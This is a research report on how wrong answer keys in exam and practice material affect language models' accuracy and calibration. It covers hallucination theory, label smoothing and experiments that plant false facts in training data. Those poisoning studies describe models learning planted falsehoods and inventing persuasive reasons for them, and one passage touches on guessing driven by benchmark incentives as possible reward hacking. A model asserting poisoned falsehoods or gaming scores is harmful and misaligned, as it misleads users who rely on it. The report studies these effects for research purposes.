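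The Indian Supreme Court's ruling on Question 56 shows that a government source does not guarantee a correct answer key, so Hong and colleagues go too far in saying that it does. They discarded questions for which the examiners had accepted several answers, so the finished set contains fewer of the ambiguous questions that are common in law.

Models from early 2025 did much worse on law than on medicine. OpenAI's o1 scored 97% on the physicians' exam but only 49% on the bar exam, below the usual pass mark of about 54%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its extended reasoning mode, passed the bar exam with 56% and met the pass requirements for 12 of the 14 licences, more than any other model. No model passed the exam for judicial scriveners, who prepare legal documents. Several models scored over 85% on the pharmacists' exam but still failed because they scored below the minimum mark in the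 exam's law subject.

The researchers compared these results with the models' scores on MMLU questions translated into Korean. The two sets of scores were close in medicine but far apart in law, as one would expect if the models knew American law better than Korean law. Wrong practice material could partly explain the gap in law, but a shortage of Korean legal text in the training data would produce the same gap.

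### Why the error rates differ so much

The medical school in Bangkok corrected 0.6% of its exam items, while an estimated 6.49% of MMLU questions have faults. The two figures count different kinds of fault, so they don't show that web material is ten times as bad as a real exam. The Bangkok figure covers only faults serious enough for the school to change the marking, whereas nearly half of MMLU's faults are unclear questions or options. The rates for wrong answer keys alone are about 0.2% in Bangkok and 1.42% in MMLU.

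The methods of finding faults also differed. The MMLU experts read every question in their sample, whereas Bangkok's course directors saw only items with suspicious results. Some of MMLU's wrong keys come from copying, a step that an exam paper does not go through.

Two other datasets show how much the measured rate depends on the method. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes the checks on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. One person wrote each question and answer, and a second answered the question without seeing the first answer. The dataset includes only questions on which the two agreed. A third person then answered 1,000 of these questions, which revealed real problems in 2.8% of them. That rate is almost five times Bangkok's, even though the set was written for the purpose and checked twice.

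The other dataset, *K12Vista* (2025), consists of school questions. Three reviewers checked 200 questions per subject and judged 99% of the questions, 96% of the answers and 94% of the worked solutions to be sound.

| Questions | What counted as a fault | How people looked for it | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangkok medical exams | Any fault that led to a correction | Directors checked suspicious items | 0.6% |
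| SimpleQA | A real problem with the question or answer | A third person answered 1,000 questions | 2.8% |
| *K12Vista* | A wrong answer | Reviewers checked a sample | 4% |
| MMLU | An unclear question or a fault in the answer | Experts checked a sample | 6.49% |
| KMMLU | A badly presented question | GPT-4o and text matching covered the whole set | 7.66% |
| Obstetrics practice questions | A broken writing rule | Reviewers checked a sample | 77% |

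Unlike the other studies, *K12Vista* also reports how often explanations are unsound. If the reviewers judged answers and solutions for the same questions, at least 2% of those questions had a right answer with an unsound explanation. Checking only the answer keys would miss these errors, but they could still affect a model, because an explanation contains many more tokens than a one-letter key and so contributes more to training.

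None of these rates applies directly to online practice material about regulations. The closest figure comes from MMLU's professional-law sample, where 2% of the answer keys were wrong, but that is only two questions.

### From a web page to a training set

A web crawler can find plenty of practice material. Open Exam Prep, a free practice site, advertises more than 390,000 questions for over 2,682 professional exams. These include 221 exams in insurance, 76 in real estate, 53 for mortgage brokers and lenders, and 22 in securities, all fields with detailed rules. A bank of this size would contain about 900 wrong keys at the Bangkok rate and about 5,500 at the MMLU rate, though both numbers only illustrate the scale. The site says it reviews and updates its content, but it has an obvious interest in saying so.

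Some sites offer "brain dumps", which they present as real exam questions. CompTIA, a certification body, explains in *Why Brain Dumps Don't Work* that people take an exam and then pool what they remember of it, and that some companies hire test-takers to do this. It says that most of the information in brain dumps is incorrect, but it gives no figures and promotes its own training products on the same page. Still, the process could easily produce errors, because someone who remembers a question may not have known the answer, and the site then has to supply a key without access to the official one.

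Developers collect much of their pretraining text with automated crawlers, which copy pages whether or not their contents are true. The Korean researchers found direct evidence that exam questions end up in such collections. They looked for runs of words that KMMLU shares with the Korean part of FineWeb2, a large corpus of web text for training models, and flagged 1.88% of KMMLU as matching. A match shows that part of a question is in the corpus, but not that the answer key or explanation is. The method can also miss reworded questions. Hong and colleagues found no matches for KMMLU-Pro, possibly because the official files weren't in the crawl or the exams were too recent.

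Wrong answers can also reach a model more directly, through fine-tuning. KMMLU has a training set as well as a test set, and a developer who fine-tunes a model on the training set teaches it the answer key, including any errors.

Developers rarely train on everything a crawler collects. They remove duplicates and junk, and many also score pages for quality. To make FineWeb-Edu, for example, the AI company Hugging Face had a language model rate a sample of web pages for educational value, trained a smaller classifier on those ratings, and kept the pages the classifier scored highly.

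A page can score highly for educational value and still contain wrong answers. Suppose two versions of a revision page on data protection are identical, except that one wrongly gives a company 72 hours to tell its customers about a breach and the other says "without undue delay". A classifier trained to recognise teaching material would probably give them nearly the same score, because both have clear questions, full explanations and a suitable subject. If so, filtering would increase the share of practice material in the training text without removing the wrong answers.

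This is an inference from how such filters work, and researchers could test it by scoring pairs of pages that differ only in whether the answer key is right. They could also count quiz pages before and after filtering, with help from a tool such as WebOrganizer, which sorts web pages by topic and format. Removing duplicates should help a little by reducing the number of exact copies of a miskeyed item, but it does less against reworded copies.

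Language models now also write practice questions, both for students and as training data for other models. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) tested such questions in data science courses. Students learned significantly more with the generated questions than without this kind of practice. But the researchers found 12 kinds of fault in the questions, including mistakes, invented facts, ambiguous answers and false assumptions. One question concerned an "arr.rank attribute", which doesn't exist for arrays in NumPy, the Python library the course apparently used.

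The study does not report how often these faults occurred, and it covered data science rather than law. The danger for regulatory questions is that a model may write new items from a page that is wrong. If it writes ten questions from a page that wrongly gives companies 72 hours to tell their customers, the same error will appear in ten differently worded texts, and a search for duplicates could leave all of them in the training set.

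## What theory predicts for a model that learns from wrong answers

If a training set contains ten rewordings of the same wrong deadline, the mistake counts ten times. This follows from the cross-entropy loss, which language models are trained to minimize. For each token in the text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so the loss is lower when the model gave a higher probability to what actually came next.

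### Why a model matches the shares in its text

Take a question with *K* possible answers that appears in many training texts, and treat each answer as a single token. Let $q_k$ be the share of texts that give answer *k*, and $p_k$ the model's probability for it. The average loss on this question is

$$L(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log p_k = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log q_k + \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

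The first sum on the right depends only on the text, so training can't change it. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the shares in the text. It is never negative and is zero only when $p_k = q_k$ for every answer, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) uses the same decomposition.

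Suppose 70% of texts correctly give the deadline for telling customers about a breach as "without undue delay", and 30% give "72 hours". With natural logarithms, a model that assigns 50% probability to the right answer has an average loss of 0.693. At 70% the loss falls to 0.611, but at 90% it rises to 0.765. Training would therefore push a model at 90% back towards 70%, even though 90% is closer to the truth.

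Statisticians call a loss "proper" if predicting the actual frequencies minimises it. Real training never reaches the overall minimum, so this property alone doesn't guarantee calibration. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a weaker condition is enough. A predictor is close to calibrated if and only if no simple adjustment to its confidence values would noticeably lower its loss.

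In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended this idea to language models that answer in free text. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where it is 70% confident, lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce the loss, so a well-trained model should already have done so. The researchers proved the link between calibration and loss, but they had to assume that pretraining leaves no such easy improvement unused. In over 650 evaluations on mathematics and trivia questions, with 50 sampled answers per question, nearly all the base models (models with no training after pretraining) were well calibrated when they answered without first reasoning step by step.

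In this theory, though, a "right" answer is whatever answer the data contain, and the proofs don't require it to be true. On trivia, the most common answer on the web is usually true, so calibration to the text looks like calibration to the truth. But if most practice pages repeat the same mistake on a regulatory question, a model calibrated to the text will be miscalibrated to the truth.

### Random and shared errors

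Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the texts on each question is wrong, but the right answer is still the most common. A model that gives its most probable answer will be right every time, but its confidence will be $1-\varepsilon$, so it will be underconfident by $\varepsilon$.

Random errors usually have this effect because they are spread over several wrong answers. If 40% of texts give the right answer and 20% give each of three wrong answers, the model still chooses correctly.

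If those 60% all give the same wrong answer, the model chooses it with 60% confidence. Increasing a shared error from 45% of the texts to 55% shifts the model's probabilities by only ten points, but it changes the model's answer from right to wrong. Every further copy of the error then raises the model's confidence in it.

A chatbot may instead sample its answer at random according to its probabilities, so it sometimes repeats an error that only a minority of the texts contain. If 5% of the texts are wrong, about 5% of its replies will be wrong too.

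### A test of 100 questions

Suppose a model exactly matches its training text on 100 questions. On 90 of them, 95% of the texts give the right answer. On the other 10, 80% of the texts give the same wrong answer and 20% give the right one.

The model gets the 90 questions right with 95% confidence and the ten wrong with 80% confidence. Its accuracy is 90%. Its mean confidence is $0.9 \times 95 + 0.1 \times 80 = 93.5\%$, so overall it seems overconfident by only 3.5 points. But its expected calibration error is

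$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.9 \times |100 - 95| + 0.1 \times |0 - 80| = 4.5 + 8 = 12.5 \text{ points}.$$

The overall gap is small because slight underconfidence on 90 questions cancels most of the severe overconfidence on ten. An evaluator who grouped together all answers with 80% to 100% confidence would get an ECE of 3.5 points and also miss the problem.

Even the correct ECE doesn't show how harmful the errors are. In this example, 12.5% of the texts are wrong. If the same number of wrong texts were spread evenly over the 100 questions, the model would answer every question correctly with 87.5% confidence, and its ECE would again be 12.5 points. The Brier score does distinguish the two cases, because it is about 0.066 when the errors are concentrated and 0.016 when they are spread evenly.

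Answer keys from practice material can hide this kind of damage. If each key is the most common answer in the texts, the model appears to get everything right. If the evaluator takes each key from one text drawn at random, about 93.5% of the model's answers will match the keys.

| Where the answer keys come from | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Apparent fault | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law | 90% | 93.5% | Overconfident by 3.5 points | 12.5 points |
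| The most common answer in the texts | 100% | 93.5% | Underconfident by 6.5 points | 6.5 points |
| One text drawn at random per question | 93.5% on average | 93.5% | None | About 0 on a large test |

In the last row, the model is calibrated purely to the text, and the damage doesn't show. Keys that follow the most common answer are worse because they mislead developers. A developer who saw 6.5 points of underconfidence and raised the model's confidence to correct it would make the model more confident in ten wrong answers.

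### Errors from clean text

Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued that language models would hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods, even if every training text were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues first presented this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and revised it for *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

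Their proof turns the model into a classifier. It counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and as an error otherwise. The test for this classifier is half true statements from the training distribution and half random errors. The proof then shows that

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2 \times \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

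Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is how often the classifier is wrong about whether a statement is valid ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability of statements above the threshold under the model and their total probability in the text. It should be small after pretraining, because otherwise scaling the model's probabilities for those statements up or down would reduce the loss.

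Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has to have seen each one to know it. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will get some wrong, unless it declines to answer more often than its training text does. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the hallucination rate after pretraining, which is roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

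Deadlines are partly arbitrary, like birthdays, since a reader can't work out from principle that a limit is 72 hours and not 48. The GDPR's 72-hour rule appears on many pages, but a notification rule for one profession in one small jurisdiction might appear once. The theory predicts more errors on the obscure rule, even without any incorrect practice material.

The bound is much weaker for multiple-choice questions because its full form subtracts two divided by the number of possible wrong answers. That term is about half a percentage point with 364 wrong dates, but 67 points with three wrong options. The bound is therefore more informative when someone asks a chatbot for a deadline without giving answer options.

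It also rests on strong assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) restates an earlier version of the bound, which requires true facts to be sparse among the possible ones and "regular", meaning roughly that no unseen fact is much more likely than another. Legal deadlines fit these assumptions poorly because legislatures reuse a few figures, such as 72 hours and 30 days, which makes a guess more likely to be right. The 2025 paper also excludes errors that depend on context missing from the prompt, such as whether a question about "the GDPR" means the EU's version or the UK's.

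The theorems' most important assumption for this report is that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues discuss false text only briefly, under the heading "Garbage in, Garbage out". They note that base models may reproduce errors from their training data, and they expect faulty data to push error rates above their bound. They don't treat this point formally because they consider it self-evident.

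In the 100-question example, every question appears many times, so the share of facts seen only once is zero and the bound predicts nothing. But a model that matched the text's distribution of answers and sampled from it would be wrong 12.5% of the time, purely because of the wrong texts.

### Why models guess when they could abstain

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do this, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule, any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

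For example, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

Licensing exams often work the same way. No ordinary exam item has "I don't know" as its correct answer, so a model that matches such text also learns to pick an option every time. That would add to the pressure Kalai and colleagues describe, although they did not study practice material.

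Their remedy is to state a penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points and abstaining scores zero, a model with probability *p* of being right should answer only when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > t.$$

With *t* at 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. The model in the 100-question example would still give all ten of its wrong answers, because its confidence in them is 80%. With *t* at 90%, it would withhold exactly those ten. This works only because a fifth of the texts did not contain the mistake. If 95% of texts had contained it, the model would be equally confident in its right and wrong answers, and no threshold could separate them.

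Kalai and colleagues also tested a way to reduce errors by Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if it found that its two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 49% to 42%, but wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%.

This check would often miss a shared error. On each of the ten bad questions, two sampled answers would be the same wrong answer 64% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.8$). Agreement between a model's answers is evidence that it has learned something consistently, but a model can also learn a widely copied mistake consistently.

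### Is guessing a matter of incentives?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the argument about incentives and attribute hallucination to the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. In their view, a transformer continues patterns of words and has no internal representation of what it does and doesn't know, so rewarding "I don't know" would only teach it another pattern. They conclude that only an outside check against a trusted source can eliminate false answers, and report that their own checker did so on their test data.

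The critics overlook half of the original argument, since Kalai and colleagues derive pretraining errors without relying on grading or a particular architecture. The SimpleQA results also count against the claim that a model can't tell when to abstain. GPT-5-mini was right on about 43% of the questions it answered. When the researchers told it to guess if unsure, it answered almost everything, but its overall accuracy rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%, which implies it was right on roughly 9% of the additional questions. Whatever the mechanism, it tended to abstain on questions it couldn't answer correctly.

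Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim about the outside check is better supported, at least for shared errors. Penalties and repeated answers use only the model's own probabilities, which contain the mistake. Comparing an answer with Article 34 adds information from outside the text that caused the mistake.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises a more limited objection. Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and a reward for not abstaining, but their analysis doesn't separate them empirically. A wrong answer about a rule could also come from a copied mistake, and it's impossible to tell from the answer alone which of the three caused it.

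### What the shares leave out

The frequency argument treats each question as separate, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them. It may answer a question correctly despite a wrong answer key because it has learned the statute from other texts. It may also get a question wrong without having seen any incorrect text, for example by applying Article 33's 72-hour limit to Article 34. Using the same parameters for every question can also prevent a model's probabilities from matching how often each answer appears in its training data. Błasiok and colleagues give a small example in which logistic regression, a simple statistical model, minimises a proper loss and is still badly calibrated. The true probability jumps from 0 to ½ to 1, but the model can only fit a smooth curve. Large networks are far more flexible, but they too can miss an exception if the rules around it all follow a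 different pattern.

A model's probabilities also depend on the words before the answer. If official pages are right and revision pages are wrong, a model can learn both answers, and the probability it gives each one depends on how often that answer appears in texts resembling the prompt. A user who phrases a question like an exam item may therefore get the revision pages' wrong answer. Experiments have tested how strongly models learn to favor some sources over others.

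If a question appears only once in the training data, with a wrong key, all of its texts are wrong, so pure frequency-matching predicts complete confidence in the mistake. But a large model may hardly retain a text it has seen once. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) proves that a model with limited memory can recall a fact wrongly even though the fact was in its training set. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) also traces errors to limited memory and, unlike Kalai and colleagues' explanation, does not rely on unseen facts. According to earlier work summarised in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026), limited capacity can favour frequent knowledge over rare facts. If so, the model may retain little of a miskeyed item that appears once, while a widely copied one makes up more of the training text and the model is more likely to retain it.

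Fine-tuning can reverse this. Developers may train a model on a small set of practice items several times, until it gives each keyed answer with near certainty, whether that answer is right or wrong. Błasiok and colleagues give a similar explanation for the poor calibration of older image classifiers, which developers trained to fit small datasets exactly. Low loss on the training examples is then a poor guide to loss on new ones.

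Other kinds of later training do not use the cross-entropy loss, so theory no longer predicts calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the open model Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on instructions with cross-entropy were better calibrated than a version further trained on people's preferences between answers. But Huang, Lu and Zeng found that instruction tuning alone made several open models overconfident on MMLU. The studies used different questions, and theory predicts that cross-entropy training produces calibration only on questions like those in the training data. A model fine-tuned on practice items might therefore be calibrated to the answer keys of similar items but overconfident on everything else.

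Later training can also remove mistakes. Kalai and colleagues note that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It may do less to correct wrong deadlines, since the people who rate a model's answers are more likely to recognise a conspiracy theory than a wrong deadline.

### Label smoothing

One remedy for overconfidence is label smoothing, which changes the target that a model learns from. Instead of treating the key as 100% right, the developer takes away a small fraction $\beta$ of the target and spreads it evenly over all *K* options. The loss is then lowest when

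$$p_k = (1-\beta)\,q_k + \frac{\beta}{K}.$$

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested the method on translated versions of MMLU. Instruction tuning on one dataset had raised the ECE of Google's small Gemma2-2B model from 5.1 to 31.7 points. With 10% smoothing, the tuned model's ECE was 4.4 points, and its accuracy was almost the same (37.0% instead of 37.2%). The gains were smaller for the two larger models, which tuning had harmed less. But in the 2025 paper, which tested three Llama 3 models, the method's benefit shrank as the models got smaller.

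Smoothing can't correct a shared error because it uses no information about which answer is true. The formula shrinks every answer's share by the same factor and adds the same amount to each, so the most common answer in the text remains the most probable.

On the 100 questions, with four options each, 10% smoothing lowers the model's confidence in its 90 right answers from 95% to 88%. It lowers confidence in the ten wrong answers from 80% to 74.5%, and all ten stay wrong. Because most of the model's answers were already underconfident, its ECE measured against the law rises from 12.5 to about 18 points.

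## Experiments that mix wrong answers into training

If the frequency argument is right, random errors should mainly lower a model's confidence, while a shared error should start to change its answers once it appears in about half of the texts on a question. Researchers can test both predictions by planting known errors in a model's training data. The experiments so far have used mathematics, general knowledge, customer messages and medicine, not exam questions about regulations, so their results apply only partly to questions about, for example, a notification deadline.

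### Does training favour the right answer?

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) asked whether a model that reads a right and a wrong answer equally often comes to prefer the right one. Krestnikov trained small transformers, with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, only on 5,000 generated mathematics problems, each with one correct and one wrong worked solution.

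One problem asks for the simplest form of 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x, which is 2x + 15. In the version of the training text with random errors, the wrong solution contains a slip and might end in 2x + 11. In the version with shared errors, all wrong solutions to problems of the same type follow one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which here gives 2x + 5.

Studies of this kind usually compare the right answer with one wrong answer and count how often the model prefers the right one. With random errors this comparison is misleading. A model may learn that half of all solutions are wrong without being able to predict which slip comes next, so it spreads the probability over all possible slips. If it gives the right answer 50% and each of 12 slips about 4%, the right answer easily beats any one of them, yet the model gives right and wrong equal weight overall. Krestnikov therefore adds up every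 wrong answer that the error generator could have produced:

$$S = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_1 + p_2 + \cdots + p_n}$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability of the right answer, $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the probabilities of the *n* possible wrong answers, and $S$ is the right answer's share. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score exactly 50%.

When the errors were random, the right answer's share averaged 59.0% over four training runs of the 86-million-parameter models. If Krestnikov had counted only the one wrong answer that appeared in the text, the share would have been 77.6%, and the usual count of preferred answers gives 87.4%. These simpler measures make the advantage over 50% look three to four times as large. A second set of problems, built differently, gave a share of 59.4%.

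The right answer's share was 48.8% against the single false rule. This was below 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the share was 49.3%, so the models had no preference for the truth.

The gap also appeared when the models generated their own solutions. On 500 test problems, the 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 35.5% for those trained with the false rule. Both groups were trained on the same proportion of wrong solutions, so the result agrees with the frequency argument.

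Changing the proportions widened the difference. When Krestnikov gave each problem four random wrong solutions and one right one, the right answer held 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone. With the false rule, preference mostly followed frequency. The smallest model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were. Counting pairs is fair here because there is only one wrong answer to compare. The shift is more gradual than the flip the theory predicts at 50%, perhaps because a small model estimates the frequencies badly.

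One false rule did not fit the pattern. It added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. Against this rule, the right answer scored 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this, so it is still unclear which kinds of shared error a model resists.

### The compression explanation, and predictable errors

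The paper's title refers to an explanation that Krestnikov has largely withdrawn. A model that predicts text well also compresses it. It can store a single false rule in little space, but it has to memorise random errors one by one. On this view, training should favour the truth more strongly when the false system contains more information.

An early test seemed to confirm this, but only because the smallest model split its probability between two wrong answers. When Krestnikov replaced the single false rule with two, chosen at random for each problem, the model's preference for the right answer rose from 47% of pairs to 79%. The right answer's aggregate share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. Another test, with a false rule that used up to 64 stored numbers, failed for a similar reason. Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for the study rather than a mechanism it measured.

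The predictability of the wrong answers may matter instead. Krestnikov trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, on text in which each wrong answer was the right product plus one of ten offsets. One digit in the problem determined the offset, so a model could learn which wrong answer to expect. The table gives the right answer's share of the probability on new problems.

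| Wrong half of the training text | 418 million parameters | 1.12 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 56.8% | 55.5% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Offset set by one digit | 44.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| No wrong answers at all | 97.9% | 98.1% | 99.0% |

With predictable offsets, the right answer lost its advantage, although it still took between 64% and 72% of the probability it shared with the specific wrong answer that the digit pointed to. Much of the remaining probability went to other wrong answers. The models may therefore have become unsure of the arithmetic rather than learned the false system. Krestnikov saved only ratios of probabilities, which can't distinguish these two possibilities.

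A practice guide that answers "72 hours" to every question containing the word "breach" would resemble the predictable offset, because the error can be predicted from the question's wording. But correct answers probably have less of an advantage in law than in arithmetic. The right answers to thousands of arithmetic problems follow from a few rules, so every correct solution helps a model with the others, whereas "without undue delay" doesn't follow from other deadlines. The nine-point advantage over random errors may therefore shrink or vanish for legal rules, while the lack of any advantage over a shared error should carry over more easily.

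Krestnikov's experiment with ordinary text, using paragraphs from Wikipedia, suggests the same. In one version of the training text, Krestnikov swapped names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan". Models trained on an even mix of true and altered paragraphs preferred the true one in only 46% to 49% of pairs. Krestnikov drew no conclusion from a version with random swaps because it had too many possible wrong paragraphs to add up.

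### Overwriting what a model already knows

Krestnikov's models had no earlier knowledge that the wrong answers could contradict. But when a developer updates an existing model with newly collected web pages, the model may have been trained on the statute long before it is trained on the wrong practice items.

*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) tested Qwen2.5, a family of open models, in sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers continued the models' pretraining on text about 52 well-known facts, written in the style of news, encyclopedias, forums, social media and academic writing. A plausible false answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France, appeared in 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the text. The researchers then asked the models about each fact in ten formats and sorted the responses into correct answers, planted false answers and "ambiguous" ones,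 which included evasive replies and anything else.

In the 2026 revision, the planted answer made up 5–9% of responses when 10% of the text was false, 27–33% when 50% was false, and more than 55% when 90% or more was false. The share of ambiguous responses stayed roughly stable, so planted answers mostly replaced correct ones. At 10% false text, the 3-billion-parameter model's responses were 64% correct, 8% false and 28% ambiguous. Excluding ambiguous responses, 11% of its answers were false, close to the share of false text.

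These figures need some caution because the 2025 version reported far more false answers (21–28% at a false share of 10%, and over 60% for most models at 50%) and found that ambiguity fell. The revised abstract also gives a figure above 55% for the 50% condition, which the detailed results contradict. Loose scoring may explain part of the difference between versions. For example, the study lists "The disc" as a successfully planted answer, although the planted answer was "ball".

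Churina and colleagues did not calculate ECE, but replacing one answer with another is a bad sign for calibration. Suppose a model is 90% confident on each of 100 questions and gets 90 right. Further training replaces 25 of the right answers with false ones but leaves its confidence unchanged, so it is now overconfident by 25 points. If the training had lowered the model's confidence on those 25 questions, the drop would have been some warning of the errors.

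The model's internal scores suggest that it came to favor the planted answer as false answers became more common, rather than simply hesitating. The researchers measured the gap between the raw scores for the first token of the right answer and of the planted one, which equals the natural logarithm of the odds between them. A model that matched its training text would have a gap of ln 9, or about +2.2, when 10% of the answers were false, zero at 50% and −2.2 at 90%. The averages for the 3-billion-parameter model were between +3 and +4 in the last layers at 10%, −1.5 at 50% and −4.5 at 90%. At 90%, the average gap corresponds to odds of about 90 to 1 for the false answer, although false answers outnumbered right ones in the text by only 9 to 1.

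This comparison is rough because it assumes that the true and false texts covered the same facts equally, and because an average over 52 questions hides large differences, with standard deviations of 3 to 6. These differences may matter most. Churina and colleagues suspect that even at 10%, a minority of facts were severely damaged and the good average hid it. That would resemble the ten confident errors in the 100-question example.

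The models could also give reasons for the planted answers. After 300 training steps on purely false text, the 7-billion-parameter model said that helium has atomic number 4 "because it has 4 protons in its nucleus", when it has two. A candidate who asked such a model to check a wrong answer key might get a persuasive explanation of why the key was right. With more training, the explanations broke down into repetition and chatter, but the false answers remained.

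### A right answer can hide a large change

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, paired each model trained on false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with a control model trained on the same number of true statements in the same positions. Any difference between the two should then come from the false content and not from the extra training.

After training on 500 false statements per country, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters still ranked the true capital first in 15 of 33 cases. But in those cases the true capital's lead over the false one had fallen from 18.4 to 0.15 nats (natural-log units) per token, a preference of about 54 to 46. In the other 18 cases, the false capital led by an average of 0.30 nats per token, or about 57 to 43. An accuracy test would have counted 15 facts as intact and 18 as lost, although on average the model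 scored the two capitals almost equally in both groups.

Here the false text produced something closer to doubt than to confident error, whereas *Layer of Truth* found wide gaps. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different amounts of training and different scores. With 1,000 false statements per country, all eight models that Tian and Rizoiu tested chose the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct questions on average.

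The false answers affected decisions much less. In a guessing game, each model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country's capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule then used the answers to pick one of eight cities. False training raised the rate of picking the planted capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Even when a model still named the right capital if asked directly, its answers in the game could lead to a wrong pick. False training also led to wrong picks other than the planted capital. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy in the game was 26.4 points lower after false training than after truthful training, while its rate of picking the planted capital was only 10.3 points higher.

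For regulatory questions, this means that a wrong answer to "What is the deadline?" is a poor guide to how a model will plan the response to a breach, and a right answer doesn't guarantee a correct plan. An evaluator would have to test both the direct question and the planning task, ideally comparing the model with an otherwise identical one trained on correct answers.

Tian and Rizoiu also planted a false claim about legal proceedings. Facebook posts from January 2020 said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during that season's bushfires. According to the police, 183 people had faced some kind of legal action, but only 24 of them were charged with deliberately lighting fires. They trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up under 2% of the training text. The model's 36 answers to questions about the fires asserted arson arrests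 15 times, compared with three times after training on corrected posts and once after training on neutral text.

Many of these answers no longer included the inflated number but still included the story of mass arrests. A wrong item about data breaches could have a similar effect. A model might stop giving the "72 hours" figure but still answer as if the deadline for telling customers were the same as the deadline for telling the regulator. Searching its answers for the wrong number would then miss the error.

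### What wrong labels do to confidence

Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that large networks can fit completely arbitrary labels, as Khan and Misri (2026) recount in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. Rolnick and colleagues showed that networks can still learn when wrong labels outnumber right ones, though they need more data. Both studies trained image classifiers from scratch, so they provide little evidence about a pretrained language model's confidence.

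Khan and Misri measured confidence directly. They fine-tuned Laya, an encoder with about 395 million parameters. Given a message and a question, Laya assigns a probability to each answer option without generating text. A typical question is which department should handle a customer's message. The format is close to a multiple-choice exam, but the messages are synthetic and the answers don't depend on law.

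The researchers replaced some of the labels in the 2,818-example training set with wrong ones. Under random noise, the wrong label could be any other option. Confusable-pair noise always used the wrong option that models trained on clean labels were most likely to choose. For instance, questions about logging in received the label for password problems. This kind of noise resembles a misconception that many authors share. The 1,065 test items kept their original labels.

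| Wrong training labels | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 93.5% | +6.6 points | 7.0 points |
| 10% random | 86.7% | 82.1% | −4.6 points | 6.4 points |
| 20% random | 83.5% | 71.2% | −12.3 points | 13.1 points |
| 40% random | 78.1% | 53.8% | −24.3 points | 24.4 points |
| 20% confusable-pair | 79.4% | 72.2% | −7.2 points | 8.9 points |

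Random noise made an overconfident model underconfident. At 10% noise, confidence fell by 11 points, but neither accuracy nor ECE revealed the drop, because accuracy barely moved and ECE was slightly lower than without noise.

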